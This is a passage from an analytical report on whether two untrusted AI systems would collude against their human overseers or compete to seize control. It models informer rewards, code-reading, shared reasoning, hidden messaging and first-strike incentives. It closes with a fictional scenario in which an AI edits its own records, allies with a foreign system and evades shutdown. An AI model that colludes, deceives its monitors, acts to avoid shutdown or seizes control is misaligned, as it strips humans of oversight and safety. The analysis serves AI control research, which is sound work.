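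The clearest positive finding from Europe comes from Borrell, García and colleagues (2024), in *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability*. They compared 243 cases from the European Union, which introduced leniency in 1996, and Spain, which did so in 2008. If leniency works, the least stable cartels should dissolve at once, so the ones authorities discover soon afterwards should be unusually long-lived. Those discovered later should be shorter-lived than cartels were before leniency. Borrell and colleagues found both effects, with average duration rising by about 98% in the short run and falling by about 57% in the long run. They couldn't tell whether leniency had made the most committed cartels, which remain hidden, any more stable.

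Other researchers are more cautious about leniency programmes. Harrington observed that they had produced hardly any applications in several countries, and he knew of no country where the number of cases had started to fall, as it should if the programmes were deterring cartels. *The effects of global leniency programs on margins and mergers* (Dong, Massa and Zaldokas, 2019) found that leniency laws reduced companies' profit margins, but that companies responded with more mergers, which partly replaced the cartels. Companies that merge no longer need to trust each other, and the same might be true of A and B if they could combine into one system.

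On the whole, I think the record shows that leniency makes conspiracies less stable, though it is hard to say by how much. Applying this to A and B is difficult for several reasons.

A cartel can't overthrow the competition authority and keep the fines, so the reward-chest problem doesn't arise with companies. Companies also have a lot to lose, since one that confesses keeps a profitable business and avoids a fine that could reach a billion euros. A system that gets nothing it values under human control has no business to protect, so the threat of punishment has little effect on it and H has to rely on the reward.

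H may also struggle to tell a true report from a false one. MAN could give officials evidence they knew how to assess, but Idowu and colleagues expect AI systems to produce summaries or probabilistic claims that are hard to check. This is a serious weakness when the informer is a rival, because A would like to be rid of B whether or not B has done anything wrong. Frequent false accusations could use up the time H needs to investigate the true ones.

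Idowu and colleagues also list some ways to cheat. Agents might take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards, or might punish an informer in later dealings. They describe one possible remedy for retaliation, a rule that Banerjee proposed in 2023 for pricing algorithms. The first algorithm to leave a price-fixing arrangement gets a guaranteed revenue, but only if the others try to punish it by cutting their prices. In theory the guarantee makes everyone leave at once, so nobody has to pay it. H could try something similar by promising A protection against B, though a price cut is much easier to observe and insure against than whatever B might do.

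A competition authority can also accept partial success, because a society can survive many undiscovered cartels. H has much less room for error. Suppose rewards halved the chance of collusion from 0.30 to 0.15. If blocking works nine times out of ten and a colluding pair succeeds half the time, the joint takeover probability would fall from 0.16 to 0.09, only slightly below the 0.10 that H faced with A alone.

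## How could two rivals trust each other enough to collude?

A deal that would benefit both systems can still fail, because either might report the plan to humans before the attempt or seize the other's share afterwards, and no court will enforce the deal. Each system therefore needs some reason to expect the other to keep it.

*On heterogeneous objectives* (Christiano, 2015) uses a small example to show how rivals could come to trust each other. Every day, each of two agents has a chance to steal a cookie, which is worth 1 point. The other agent can interfere, in which case the thief loses 2 points and the one who interfered gains 1. The agents can collude despite this incentive to interfere, which would otherwise deter both from stealing. If they can bind themselves to leave each other alone, both will steal. If they can't, either can punish interference the next day. Agents that meet only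 once may still be able to see how the other reasons, or may guess that the other reasons as they do. To prevent collusion, H has to block all of these routes, because A and B need only one.

### Meeting again tomorrow

Suppose A and B repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report, and after each round there is a chance δ that they will play another. Each keeps quiet until the other informs, then informs in every later round.

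If A sticks to the rule, it gets 3 points a round. If A informs now, it gets 5 points once and 1 point in each later round. Game theorists call these payoffs R (3, for mutual silence), T (5, for informing alone) and P (1, for mutual informing). This R has nothing to do with the reward R in the last section. Silence is at least as good for A when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

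So A and B can sustain their silence if the chance of another round is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both choices are worth 6 points. The cookie example has the same threshold, with T = 2, R = 1 and P = 0. If A also cares less about later points than about present ones, δ is lower than the chance of another round. Repetition doesn't guarantee silence, though, since informing in every round remains an equilibrium whatever δ is.

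H can raise the threshold by rewarding a lone informer more, but the required reward grows quickly. A payoff of 9 raises the threshold to 0.75, and a payoff of 21 raises it to 0.9. Large rewards also give A and B a new way to cheat. Once T exceeds 6, they do better by taking turns to inform than by both keeping quiet. Idowu and colleagues warn about this reward-collecting scheme.

Keeping reports secret may be easier. If B discovers A's betrayal only after k rounds, A collects 5 points in each of those rounds, and the condition for collusion becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. With a delay of five rounds, δ has to be at least 0.87. Sealed-bid auctions strain cartels in the same way, as Idowu and colleagues explain, because a member can undercut the agreed price and win the contract before the others notice. But if H acts on a report about B, B will easily guess who made it.

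Repetition also does little to sustain collusion in the last round. If both systems know which round is last, neither can punish the other afterwards, so both inform on each other. The threat of punishment then has no force in the round before, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. A joint takeover is a last round if the stronger system can destroy the other soon afterwards. Repeated play therefore explains a long exchange of small favours, in which A and B overlook each other's minor breaches, better than it explains a coup. Those favours could still matter a great deal if each one gives both systems a little more access.

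### Reading each other's code

The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that two players can cooperate in a single round if each submits a program to play for it and each program can read the other's code before acting. He called a Nash equilibrium between such programs a program equilibrium. In his simplest example, the program keeps quiet if the opponent's code is identical to its own and informs otherwise. If A and B both submit this program, both get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program informs and B gets at most 1.

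This program is easy to defeat, because it fails to recognize a friendly opponent if a single variable has been renamed. Later researchers replaced the comparison with a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called DupocBot, which searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will keep quiet against DupocBot. If it finds one, it keeps quiet, and otherwise it informs. No opponent can exploit DupocBot as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

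Two copies of DupocBot will keep quiet when they meet, if the limit on proof length is large enough. This is much less obvious, because each keeps quiet only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to depend on the other's proof, and so on without end. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, shows that if a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "DupocBot keeps quiet when it meets its copy". It follows from the code that if a short enough proof of this existed, the program would find it and keep quiet. The proof system can therefore prove the conditional, and by the theorem it can prove the statement too, so both programs find the proof.

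Duclaux and colleagues also showed that DupocBot informs on its mirror image, a program that keeps quiet unless it can prove that the opponent will inform. Swapping the two actions throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length, so a program and its mirror image must do opposite things when they meet. Since nobody can exploit DupocBot, it must be the one that informs, and the rival that keeps quiet by default loses to the one that demands proof.

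In practice, proofs have worked only for programs written for the purpose. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's code. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

With language models, an AI could realistically judge whether a rival will cooperate instead of having to prove it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names removed, and 84% of the time with every name in the code scrambled. Glass tested nine strategies written as short documents in ordinary English instead of code. A language model read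 both players' documents and decided whether one would share a sum of money with the other. The strategy of sharing only with those who would share back came first, and never sharing came last, just behind always sharing.

Suppose A keeps quiet when it judges that B's program will, informs otherwise, and judges correctly with probability a. B then earns an average of 3a points with a quiet program and 5(1 − a) + a with an informing one. The quiet program earns more if a exceeds 5/7, or about 71%, so an accuracy of 88% would be more than enough.

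But Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test used short programs that nobody had written to mislead the reader. A and B are presumably neural networks with billions of learned numbers rather than readable rules. A would also need to know that the B it inspected is the B that will act, and H controls the machines they both run on. So in an arrangement H built, code reading is one of the easier routes to collusion for H to block. Two systems that had escaped and could show each other their own files would be in a much better position.

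### How much do they need to know?

A might know which company trained B, or how B answers certain questions, without having B's code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability for each program its opponent might be. Each program also has a level of caution. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates only if it assigns at least 80% probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity.

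They tested eight simple programs, including DupocBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect, in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They varied transparency, meaning the fraction of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that its information removed, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. At each step, they listed the equilibria and ran simulations of populations in which higher-scoring programs became more common.

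Cooperation emerged abruptly as transparency increased. With a caution of 0.8, both players defected in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Less cautious programs needed much less transparency. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 if programs learned about each other's behaviour and 0.07 if they learned about similarities in the code. Programs that insisted on certainty cooperated only at full transparency. This cooperation is collusion if the two players are supposed to be watching each other.

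The exact thresholds don't carry over to A and B, since they depend on the payoffs and on which eight programs take part. Some outcomes also depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. If the main analysis assumes the wrong answer to that problem, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. So the evidence that knowledge helps collusion is stronger than the evidence that collusion begins at a single sharp threshold.

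A theorem in the same paper may be more useful to H. Suppose each player can always swap its program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. The only stable outcomes in pure strategies are then those of the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players inform on each other. So A can know many facts about B and still be unable to trust it, if none of those facts shows what B will do when it counts. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of testing. A can ask B thousands of questions and learn how B behaves under test, but this doesn't help if B can tell a test from the real thing. The two systems have this problem with each other, as human developers do with both of them.

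H can therefore make collusion harder by controlling what A and B learn about each other. Idowu and colleagues describe a similar case in which the European Commission made container shipping lines stop announcing non-binding future prices, because the announcements helped them coordinate. H could hide from A which model B is, limit how many questions A can ask, and change B's version without notice. But B can't block A without seeing what A does, and a long record of A's work would also teach B how A behaves. H could reduce this by showing B each plan without naming its author, though a capable B might recognise the style.

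### The same decision in two places

A and B may not need to observe each other if they reason in the same way. Suppose A is certain that B will make the same decision as A. Either both will keep quiet and get 3, or both will inform and get 1, so A keeps quiet. If their decisions match with probability m, keeping quiet is worth 3m and informing is worth 5(1 − m) + m. The break-even point is m = 5/7, the same as for reading code.

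Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this is good reasoning. Those who reject it point out that A's choice has no effect on B's, and that A gets more by informing, whatever B does. Its defenders answer that if two agents run the same procedure, that procedure determines both choices. Only A's actual reasoning matters for H. Christiano notes that developers have some influence over this, because they choose which behavior to reward in training.

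Some people expect very capable systems to end up reasoning alike even if they start out different. Any goal and situation has a best course of action, so as A and B improve, both should get closer to the methods that find it. A and B could then predict each other far better than H could predict either, and H would be left out of their bargain because H couldn't follow the reasoning behind it.

This argument is fairly convincing for copies of one system, but less so for rivals. A and B have different goals, so they can reason in the same way and still choose different actions. Shared reasoning can also lead both of them to inform on each other. Glass points out that if two players each share only with those who would share with them, their rules are equally consistent with both sharing and both taking everything, and don't determine which happens. A coup would also require A and B to settle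 on a time, a method and a division of the winnings without communicating. Collusion through reasoning alone is most likely to take the form of keeping quiet about what the other is doing, because that takes no planning.

### A successor that serves both

A and B could avoid having to trust each other after a takeover by building a third system that works for both of them and handing everything over to it. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied the general case in which two players with different beliefs and goals jointly build a machine to act for them. He derived a condition that the machine's behaviour must meet if no alternative would make one player better off without making the other worse off.

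The machine gives each player's goals a weight, and the weights shift towards the player whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. Suppose the weights start equal, and A gives some event an 80% chance while B gives it 20%. If the event happens, A's goals count four times as much as B's from then on, and if it doesn't, the reverse is true. Both can accept this in advance because each expects to be right.

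Critch assumes that the players have common knowledge of their situation, which rivals seldom have. *New paper* (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Critch's result, lists this as an open problem. It also lists the problem that the players may have different fallback options if the talks fail. For instance, A's fallback might be a generous reward from H for informing.

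A joint successor would remove some of the fear of betrayal after a takeover, but it wouldn't stop B from informing H about A now. A and B would also have to give the new system exactly the goals they had agreed on, which their own developers failed to do with them, and each would have to check that the other hadn't tampered with it. They could hardly build it while H was monitoring them. If they waited until H had lost control, the stronger system would be tempted to keep everything. The plan therefore suits systems so far ahead of humans that they have solved alignment for themselves.

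### Who talks to whom

A more ordinary argument for collusion comes from history. European empires that had fought each other for centuries still divided other people's land between them. They didn't need to like each other, because they talked to each other much more often than to the people who lived there, and could adjust the terms each time.

Suppose H offers A a reward for informing. Before H next speaks to A, the two systems may have exchanged thousands of messages. A can mention H's offer to get better terms from B, and B can raise its bid. When H comes back, its offer is out of date, and H may not know what it is bidding against. The bidding war from the last section could therefore go badly for H even if H has plenty to offer.

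The argument is stronger on how rivals find a bargain than on how they enforce one. There are also historical counterexamples, such as the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, who played Britain and France against each other for about half a century after 1701. Much also depends on who controls communication between the systems. Two systems that meet on the open internet can negotiate as fast as they like. In a built arrangement, H can limit A and B to a few short messages and spend far longer talking to each of them. That would give H the advantage, unless A and B can hide messages in ordinary text. Language models have done this in experiments that Idowu and colleagues cite.

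### Six conditions and their opposites

Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier, and their opposites, which make it harder. The last column applies his list to two systems.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | If there are only A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Few |
| A plot that survives some refusals | A plot that fails if anyone refuses | One informer is enough, if H acts in time |
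| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and goals | H can choose a B unlike A |
| Free communication | Narrow channels | H can restrict it in a built arrangement |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can barely observe | H can set separate tasks and erase memory between them |
| Shared knowledge that these conditions hold | Little shared knowledge of them | Hard to prevent if A and B are very capable |

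Drexler adds that developers have ordinary reasons to prefer the middle column. Several different systems produce better proposals than one, critics find more errors when their job differs from the proposer's, and a fixed model that treats each question separately gives more consistent results. Preventing collusion would therefore take little extra effort.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, is the best-known opponent of this view. He argues that if twenty systems much smarter than humans would all do better by cooperating, it is presumptuous to think humans can stop them, since they may well find a method nobody thought of. He suggests one method himself, in which each system simulates a range of possible versions of the others and cooperates if enough of those versions would too.

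That is close to the caution rule that Duclaux and colleagues tested. They found that the rule can sustain complete cooperation, which supports Yudkowsky. But it failed when the programs had too little information about each other, which gives Drexler some support, since limiting that information is part of his plan.

Drexler, in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, answered that dismissing promising approaches "calls for something like a theorem". He claims only that some workable design exists, so his opponents have to show that every design fails, and one example of a failing design isn't enough. Yudkowsky replied that a formal proof was unlikely, since some possible set of twenty systems surely includes one that would betray the others. He asked instead which systems training will produce, and how people could use systems too weak to cooperate with each other to protect the world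 from stronger ones a few months later. Drexler thinks the weaker systems could help design and test defences in advance.

The researcher Adam Jermyn raised more practical doubts in the same discussion. He argued that copies of a model might collude because they have no reason to betray each other, that developers can't do much to restrict communication between models that work over the internet, and that large language models share much of their knowledge because they learn from much of the same text. Drexler replied that each of these points rules out only some designs. He accepts that copies will give the same deceptive answer to the same question, and he would often treat several copies as a single source. But he thinks designers can keep copies from sharing new information or a common clock, and can rerun them from a saved state to see how they behave when circumstances change.

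Drexler has the stronger logical argument. Nobody has shown that collusion is inevitable, and the routes to trust described above all need something that H might be able to withhold. But H has to know that the design it has built is safe, not just that a safe design exists. Jermyn's request for probabilities seems more useful to H than either side's demand for proof, because H can accept some chance of collusion, as the earlier calculation showed, but needs to know roughly how large it is.

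### Two systems instead of twenty

Drexler's argument, like his later work on "open agencies", relies on large and varied groups, so it does not cover the case where H has only A and B. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad (David Dalrymple) accepts the case for large groups and says that they need careful design. He has no general objection to using many AI components, since his own proposal does so. But he agrees with Yudkowsky about unconstrained two-player games such as debate, where he expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the systems become more superintelligent.

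If the systems decide independently, having more of them makes it more likely that one will inform. If each has a 90% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that nobody informs is 81% with two systems and 12% with twenty. But if the twenty are so alike that they all decide the same way, the chance is 90%, the same as with one system, and H gains nothing from the extra eighteen. A real outsider can break up collusion. Idowu and colleagues recount how three French mobile phone companies had avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth entered the market in 2012 and forced them to compete.

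A larger group also protects informers, because it is harder to tell who talked. If A and B collude alone and A informs, B knows at once that it was A and can punish A if they meet again, but in a group of twenty B would have nineteen suspects.

On the other hand, it is easier to give two systems opposed interests than to do so for twenty. Christiano suggests training two learners in a game that is nearly zero-sum, so that they have very little to gain from a bargain. He also gives a reason to doubt that ordinary training produces colluders. After each example, training adjusts a system slightly so that it would have done better on that example. If an agent lets a theft pass, hoping for a later favour, a version that stopped the theft would have scored higher, so training favours that version. This is mathematically guaranteed for simple problems, in which small improvements always lead towards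 the best solution.

Large neural networks don't have that guarantee, and Christiano allows that training might produce a system with its own aims and a tendency to collude. He also agrees that we should expect several agents with conflicting long-term goals to pursue some combination of those goals. A and B are such agents by assumption. His argument gives H a reason to think such a pair is less likely to arise, but little reassurance once H has one.

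Even with only two models, H can run many instances of each, give every instance one narrow task, and erase its memory afterwards. Christiano likes this approach because a plot would then need the cooperation of many short-lived agents, each with little ability to carry out a complicated plan. The approach weakens repeated play and slows negotiation. It does much less to prevent collusion based on similar reasoning, because ten instances of A share A's goals and will tend to make the same choice. Ten instances of A and ten of B therefore behave more like two systems than twenty independent ones.

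## What happens if they fight over control instead?

A and B may never reach a deal, and each may try to take control first. The earlier calculation gave each system a fixed chance of taking over, but a system with a rival may try harder or act sooner than it would alone. Either response changes the danger to H.

### A contest with humans in it

Economists model struggles like this as contests, in which each side puts in effort to improve its chance of winning a prize. The most popular version is the Tullock contest, which Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to study lobbying. Each side's chance of winning is its effort divided by the total effort, so if A puts in 3 units and B puts in 1, A has a 75% chance of winning.

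One of the players always wins that contest, so it leaves out the possibility that humans stay in charge. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a variation with a constant added to the total, so that sometimes nobody gets the prize. Here the constant is the human defence, h, and humans keep control if neither AI wins. If A spends a and B spends b, A takes over with probability a/(h + a + b), and B with probability b/(h + a + b).

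Suppose control of the world is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the loser, effort costs its own amount, and h = 0.25. A alone chooses a to maximise

a/(h + a) − a

A does best when a small increase in its effort raises its probability of takeover by the same amount. This happens when h/(h + a)² = 1, which gives h + a = √h = 0.5. Since h is 0.25, A's effort is also 0.25, and it takes over with probability 0.50.

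With B in the contest, A maximises a/(h + a + b) − a, and the condition becomes

(h + b)/(h + a + b)² = 1

B faces the same condition with a and b swapped, so both spend the same amount and h + a = (h + 2a)². With h = 0.25 this reduces to 4a² = 0.1875, so each spends about 0.217. Each then wins with probability 0.317, and the chance that one of them takes over is 0.634.

Each rival puts in a little less effort than A would alone, but their combined effort is 0.433, which is 73% more. Extra effort wins A some control that humans would otherwise have kept and some that B would have won. A counts both as gains, although taking control from B doesn't increase the total the two of them hold.

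A colluding pair that acted as one would have no reason to compete for B's part. It would face the same problem as A alone, spend 0.25 in total and succeed with probability 0.50. So rivalry can be worse for H than collusion. It is also worse for the two systems here, since each has an expected gain of 0.100 as a rival and would have 0.125 if they colluded.

That seems to contradict the earlier arithmetic, in which a colluding pair succeeded five times as often as a lone system, but different things hold the systems back in the two cases. In the contest, A could always try harder and stops only because more effort isn't worth it. Suppose instead that neither system can put in more than 0.10 of effort. A alone then takes over with probability 0.29, and the pair with probability 0.44, whether they are rivals or partners, because both use all the effort they can. If partners can also cover for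 each other, collusion is again the worse case. The contest result therefore matters most for systems that hold back because more effort isn't worth it, and least for systems that are already doing all they can.

Each additional rival raises the risk, but by less than the one before. A third raises it to 0.68, and no number of rivals can raise it above 0.75. How evenly the rivals are matched matters more than how many there are. If each unit of B's effort is only half as effective as A's, B does best to stay out and the risk remains 0.50. If it is three quarters as effective, B joins in and the risk is 0.59. H can also compensate by strengthening the defence. Raising h from 0.25 to 0.375 brings the risk from two equal rivals back to 0.50.

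In this model, a stronger defence also makes the two rivals spend less, but H shouldn't rely on that because it depends on the exact form of the contest. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak (2019), in *Contests with draws*, found that in a different family of models the possibility of a draw can make players spend more than in an ordinary Tullock contest, even if a draw gives them nothing.

### Effort spent on the rival

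So far, both systems have put all their effort into winning. If each still has a total of 0.217 but spends a share of it on blocking the other, and a unit of blocking works just like a unit of human defence, the chance that one of them takes over is 0.634 × (1 − share). That chance falls below 0.50 once each spends more than about 21% of its effort on blocking, and to 0.32 if each spends half. If each system's blocking hinders only its rival and not itself, the threshold is about 28%.

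The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on whether the two systems put their effort into winning control or into stopping each other. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, makes the same distinction for lobbyists, who can improve their own case or damage a particular rival's. Konrad calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon. When there are many contestants, damaging one of them helps all the others too, so the saboteur does all the work for a fraction of the benefit. With only A and B, the saboteur doesn't share the benefit with other rivals. This is some consolation for H, because two systems can also collude more easily than twenty. *Sabotage in contests*, a survey of the economics literature, adds that most sabotage is aimed at the most able contestant. If A and B behaved like that, the more dangerous of the two would meet more resistance.

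But in the contest above, A wouldn't choose to block B, because any effort A puts into winning already lowers B's chance and also raises A's. And if A doesn't care whether B or humans end up in control, it gains nothing by helping the humans.

Dread of B changes this. It reduced what H had to offer for A's help when A was deciding whether to inform, but in a contest it can make A fight harder. If each system thinks the other's rule would be as bad as its own would be good, each one's effort rises from 0.217 to 0.375 and the chance of a takeover rises from 0.634 to 0.75, because the obvious way for each to keep the other out of power is to take power first. At that point, A would prefer to put its next unit of effort into blocking only if that unit were about 2.7 times as effective as a unit spent on winning.

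That condition isn't very demanding if H can receive reports. A might stop B completely with one message containing good evidence, while seizing control of the world presumably takes a lot of work. In an open rivalry, A has to stop B by force, and there is much less reason to expect that to be comparatively easy. A working way to report therefore changes the contest considerably, even if A and B have the same goals.

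### Striking first

A lone system can wait until a takeover attempt is very likely to succeed, but waiting that long is too risky for a system with a rival, because the rival may act in the meantime.

Suppose A's chance of success doubles every year, and f is the probability that B wins during the next year or otherwise ends A's chances. Waiting a year improves A's odds if 2 × (1 − f) is more than 1, so A should wait unless f is above one half. If A's chance grows by only 20% a year, A should act now when f is above one sixth. These thresholds don't depend on how good A's chance is today, so a weak system that is falling behind should try even if it expects to fail 99 times in 100. A system whose developers are about to replace it with a newer version is in roughly that position.

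*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models the decision more formally. An AI system earns a reward r in every period until humans shut it down, but it can give up some reward once to seize control and remove that danger for good. If the chance of shutdown is 1% per period and the system values each period 1% less than the one before, seizing control is worth giving up to about 49r. Saklakov's model has only one AI system, but a rival can be added as another way to lose everything. If B adds two percentage points to the danger in each period, A would give up as much as about 74r.

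The humans in this model can strike first too. Saklakov argues that if the system loses nothing by attacking, humans who know this will try to shut it down, so no peaceful equilibrium exists. Saklakov only conjectures that, among several AI systems, one with nothing to lose from attacking could destabilise the arrangement and draw the others into the conflict. For example, one of two misaligned systems might confront humans early to get ahead of the other.

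The conjecture has no proof yet. The model also assumes that every takeover attempt succeeds, which removes A's main reason to wait, so A would probably act later than the model predicts. The model still shows why B's presence would lead A to act sooner.

An early strike can be good news for H. If A attempts a takeover out of fear of B, it is less likely to succeed than if it had prepared for years, and humans learn from a failed attempt what they are dealing with. If many systems wanted control and their power grew slowly, we would expect a good deal of clumsy plotting, sabotage and mutual accusation before any of them succeeded, rather than a sudden flawless coup with no warning.

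Suppose A alone would have waited until its chance of success was 0.60. With B around, A rushes and tries when its chance is only 0.05. This lowers the overall risk of takeover only if H responds to the warning. If H learns nothing from a failed attempt, B can still wait and then try with a chance of 0.60, so the risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.62, slightly higher than the original 0.60. If the failed attempt leads H to halve B's chance to 0.30, the risk falls to about 0.34.

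Humans might misread the first attempt as an ordinary fault, or decide it was a one-off. A might also exploit the warning by provoking a rival into a limited attack, serious enough that humans stop building new systems but not so serious that they turn off the ones they already trust, such as A. And the argument fails if power grows very fast. A system that goes from harmless to overwhelming in a few weeks has little to fear from rivals and gives little warning.

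### Rulers who divided their armies

Rulers who fear a military coup have long used a similar strategy, known as counterbalancing. The political scientist Erica De Bruin describes it in a 2020 Hamilton College interview, *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, as splitting a state's armed power between competing organisations. A presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia reports to the ruler separately from the army and can reach the places that plotters would need to seize.

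De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed. But it is not associated with fewer attempts, and creating a new security force increases the odds of an attempt in the following year. Her later book uses data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, which she compiled from more than 2,200 documents and other sources, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021).

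Rival forces raise r, the chance of blocking an attempt, but they don't make anybody less inclined to try. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* notes that nearly half of all coup attempts succeed. If a new force made attempts 50% more common for a year, it would have to cut their success rate from one half to below one third to make the ruler safer that year.

H can also learn from why counterbalancing works. De Bruin closely studied sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, and found that a rival force's incentive to resist mattered more than the difficulty of coordinating a plot across forces whose commanders rarely meet. Members of a presidential guard, for example, expect a new regime to demote or disband them, so they fight it. If this carries over to AI systems, H will gain less from keeping A and B from talking to each other than from making sure B has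 something to lose if A wins.

The comparison between guards and AI systems is weakest here. A presidential guard has pay, status and a future under the present ruler, while B by default has nothing comparable to protect. The coup evidence therefore supports adding a second untrusted system only if H gives that system a real stake in the present arrangement.

The extra attempts in the first year probably have several causes. Duck of Minerva quotes De Bruin's explanation that a new force breeds resentment in the army. Even without resentment, A could see that its chances will only get worse once B has settled in, which gives it a reason to move now. H could reduce this danger by having B fully in place before A learns about it.

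The type of force also matters. New popular militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no significant effect, according to The Strategy Bridge. This counts slightly against H, because an intelligence service that watches the army is the closest match to a B that monitors A. But De Bruin could not rule out that rulers created new forces because they already expected a coup.

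Other researchers got different results. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, argued that dividing the military lowers the risk of a coup only until there are about two equally strong organisations, after which the risk may rise again. Data from 1975 to 1999 supported this for coup attempts but not for whether they succeeded. Jin (2024), in *Coup-proofing*, says the evidence on counterbalancing is inconsistent and depends on which forces researchers count. In one study Jin cites, the number of ground combat organisations had no significant effect, but the presence of paramilitary forces reduced both coup attempts and their success.

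If having two equal forces is best, that would be encouraging for an arrangement with only A and B. The contest model implies the opposite, because in it two equal rivals are more dangerous than two unequal ones. The models probably differ because rival armies direct much of their effort at each other, while rivals in the basic contest direct all of it at the prize.

### When the builders race too

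So far, the human defence h has been a fixed number, which makes sense if one developer runs both systems. In an open rivalry, the companies or countries that build the two systems also compete. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model how this competition affects safety.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Teams also have a level of enmity, e. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 another team's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

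The easiest case to solve is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of watching another team win is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster in races it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The two balance at

s = µ/(en)

and s can't go above 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger µ increases it, because when skill dominates the race, a team gains little by cutting corners.

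The next table applies their formulas to teams with the maximum enmity, e = 1, and µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 0.60 |
| Only its own capability | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Every team's capability | 0.42 | 0.67 |

A single team would have no reason to cut safety, so all the risk in the table comes from competition. Halving the enmity reduces the 0.33 to 0.19 and the 0.42 to 0.23.

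Surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. When every team knows every capability, the leader can be careful if it is far ahead of the second team, but it becomes reckless if the race is close, much as evenly matched rivals are the most dangerous in the Tullock contest. More teams usually increase the risk, but there is an exception when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, for instance, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

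Revealing capabilities has more mixed effects in a later model, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, because rivals may discover either that they are close or that they are far apart. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of victory.

The human defence, h, may fall just when the rivalry between A and B makes a higher h necessary. If racing developers let h drop from 0.25 to 0.10, the chance that one of two equal rivals takes over rises from 0.634 to 0.83. A lone system facing the weaker defence would take over with probability 0.68. The worst combination in this contest is therefore two evenly matched systems built by evenly matched developers.

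### Damage, threats and a settlement

Humans can keep control and still suffer badly. In the contest with h = 0.25, two rivals spend 73% more effort than a lone system. Their total effort stays the same if they redirect a fifth of it at each other, which brings the chance of takeover back to 0.50. If the damage to everyone else grows with the amount of fighting, humans then face the same risk of losing control as they would with a lone system, but in a more violent world.

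Coups show the same pattern. They seldom lead to civil war, but an armed counterweight makes one more likely, according to The Strategy Bridge. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963 and a coup in 1965 that turned into a civil war. A fight between two armies may be better for the ruler than a quick defeat, but it may be worse for the people living between them, who are part of H.

Fighting is also wasteful for the fighters, so rivals have a reason to stop and bargain. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) works through this idea in a fictional scenario. The scenario is evidence only of what some careful people find plausible, but it fills in steps that the equations leave out.

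Agent-4, an American system, expects its developers to discover its hidden goals. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with Deep-1, a misaligned Chinese system. The two combine into a single organisation of interdependent copies so that neither can easily betray the other. In the United States, the president orders Agent-4 and a largely trustworthy system called Elara-3 to test each other. Elara-3 becomes convinced that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has edited its own records and points to Elara-3's most suspicious behaviour, so the human experts get an ambiguous result. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, but too late to stop the copies abroad.

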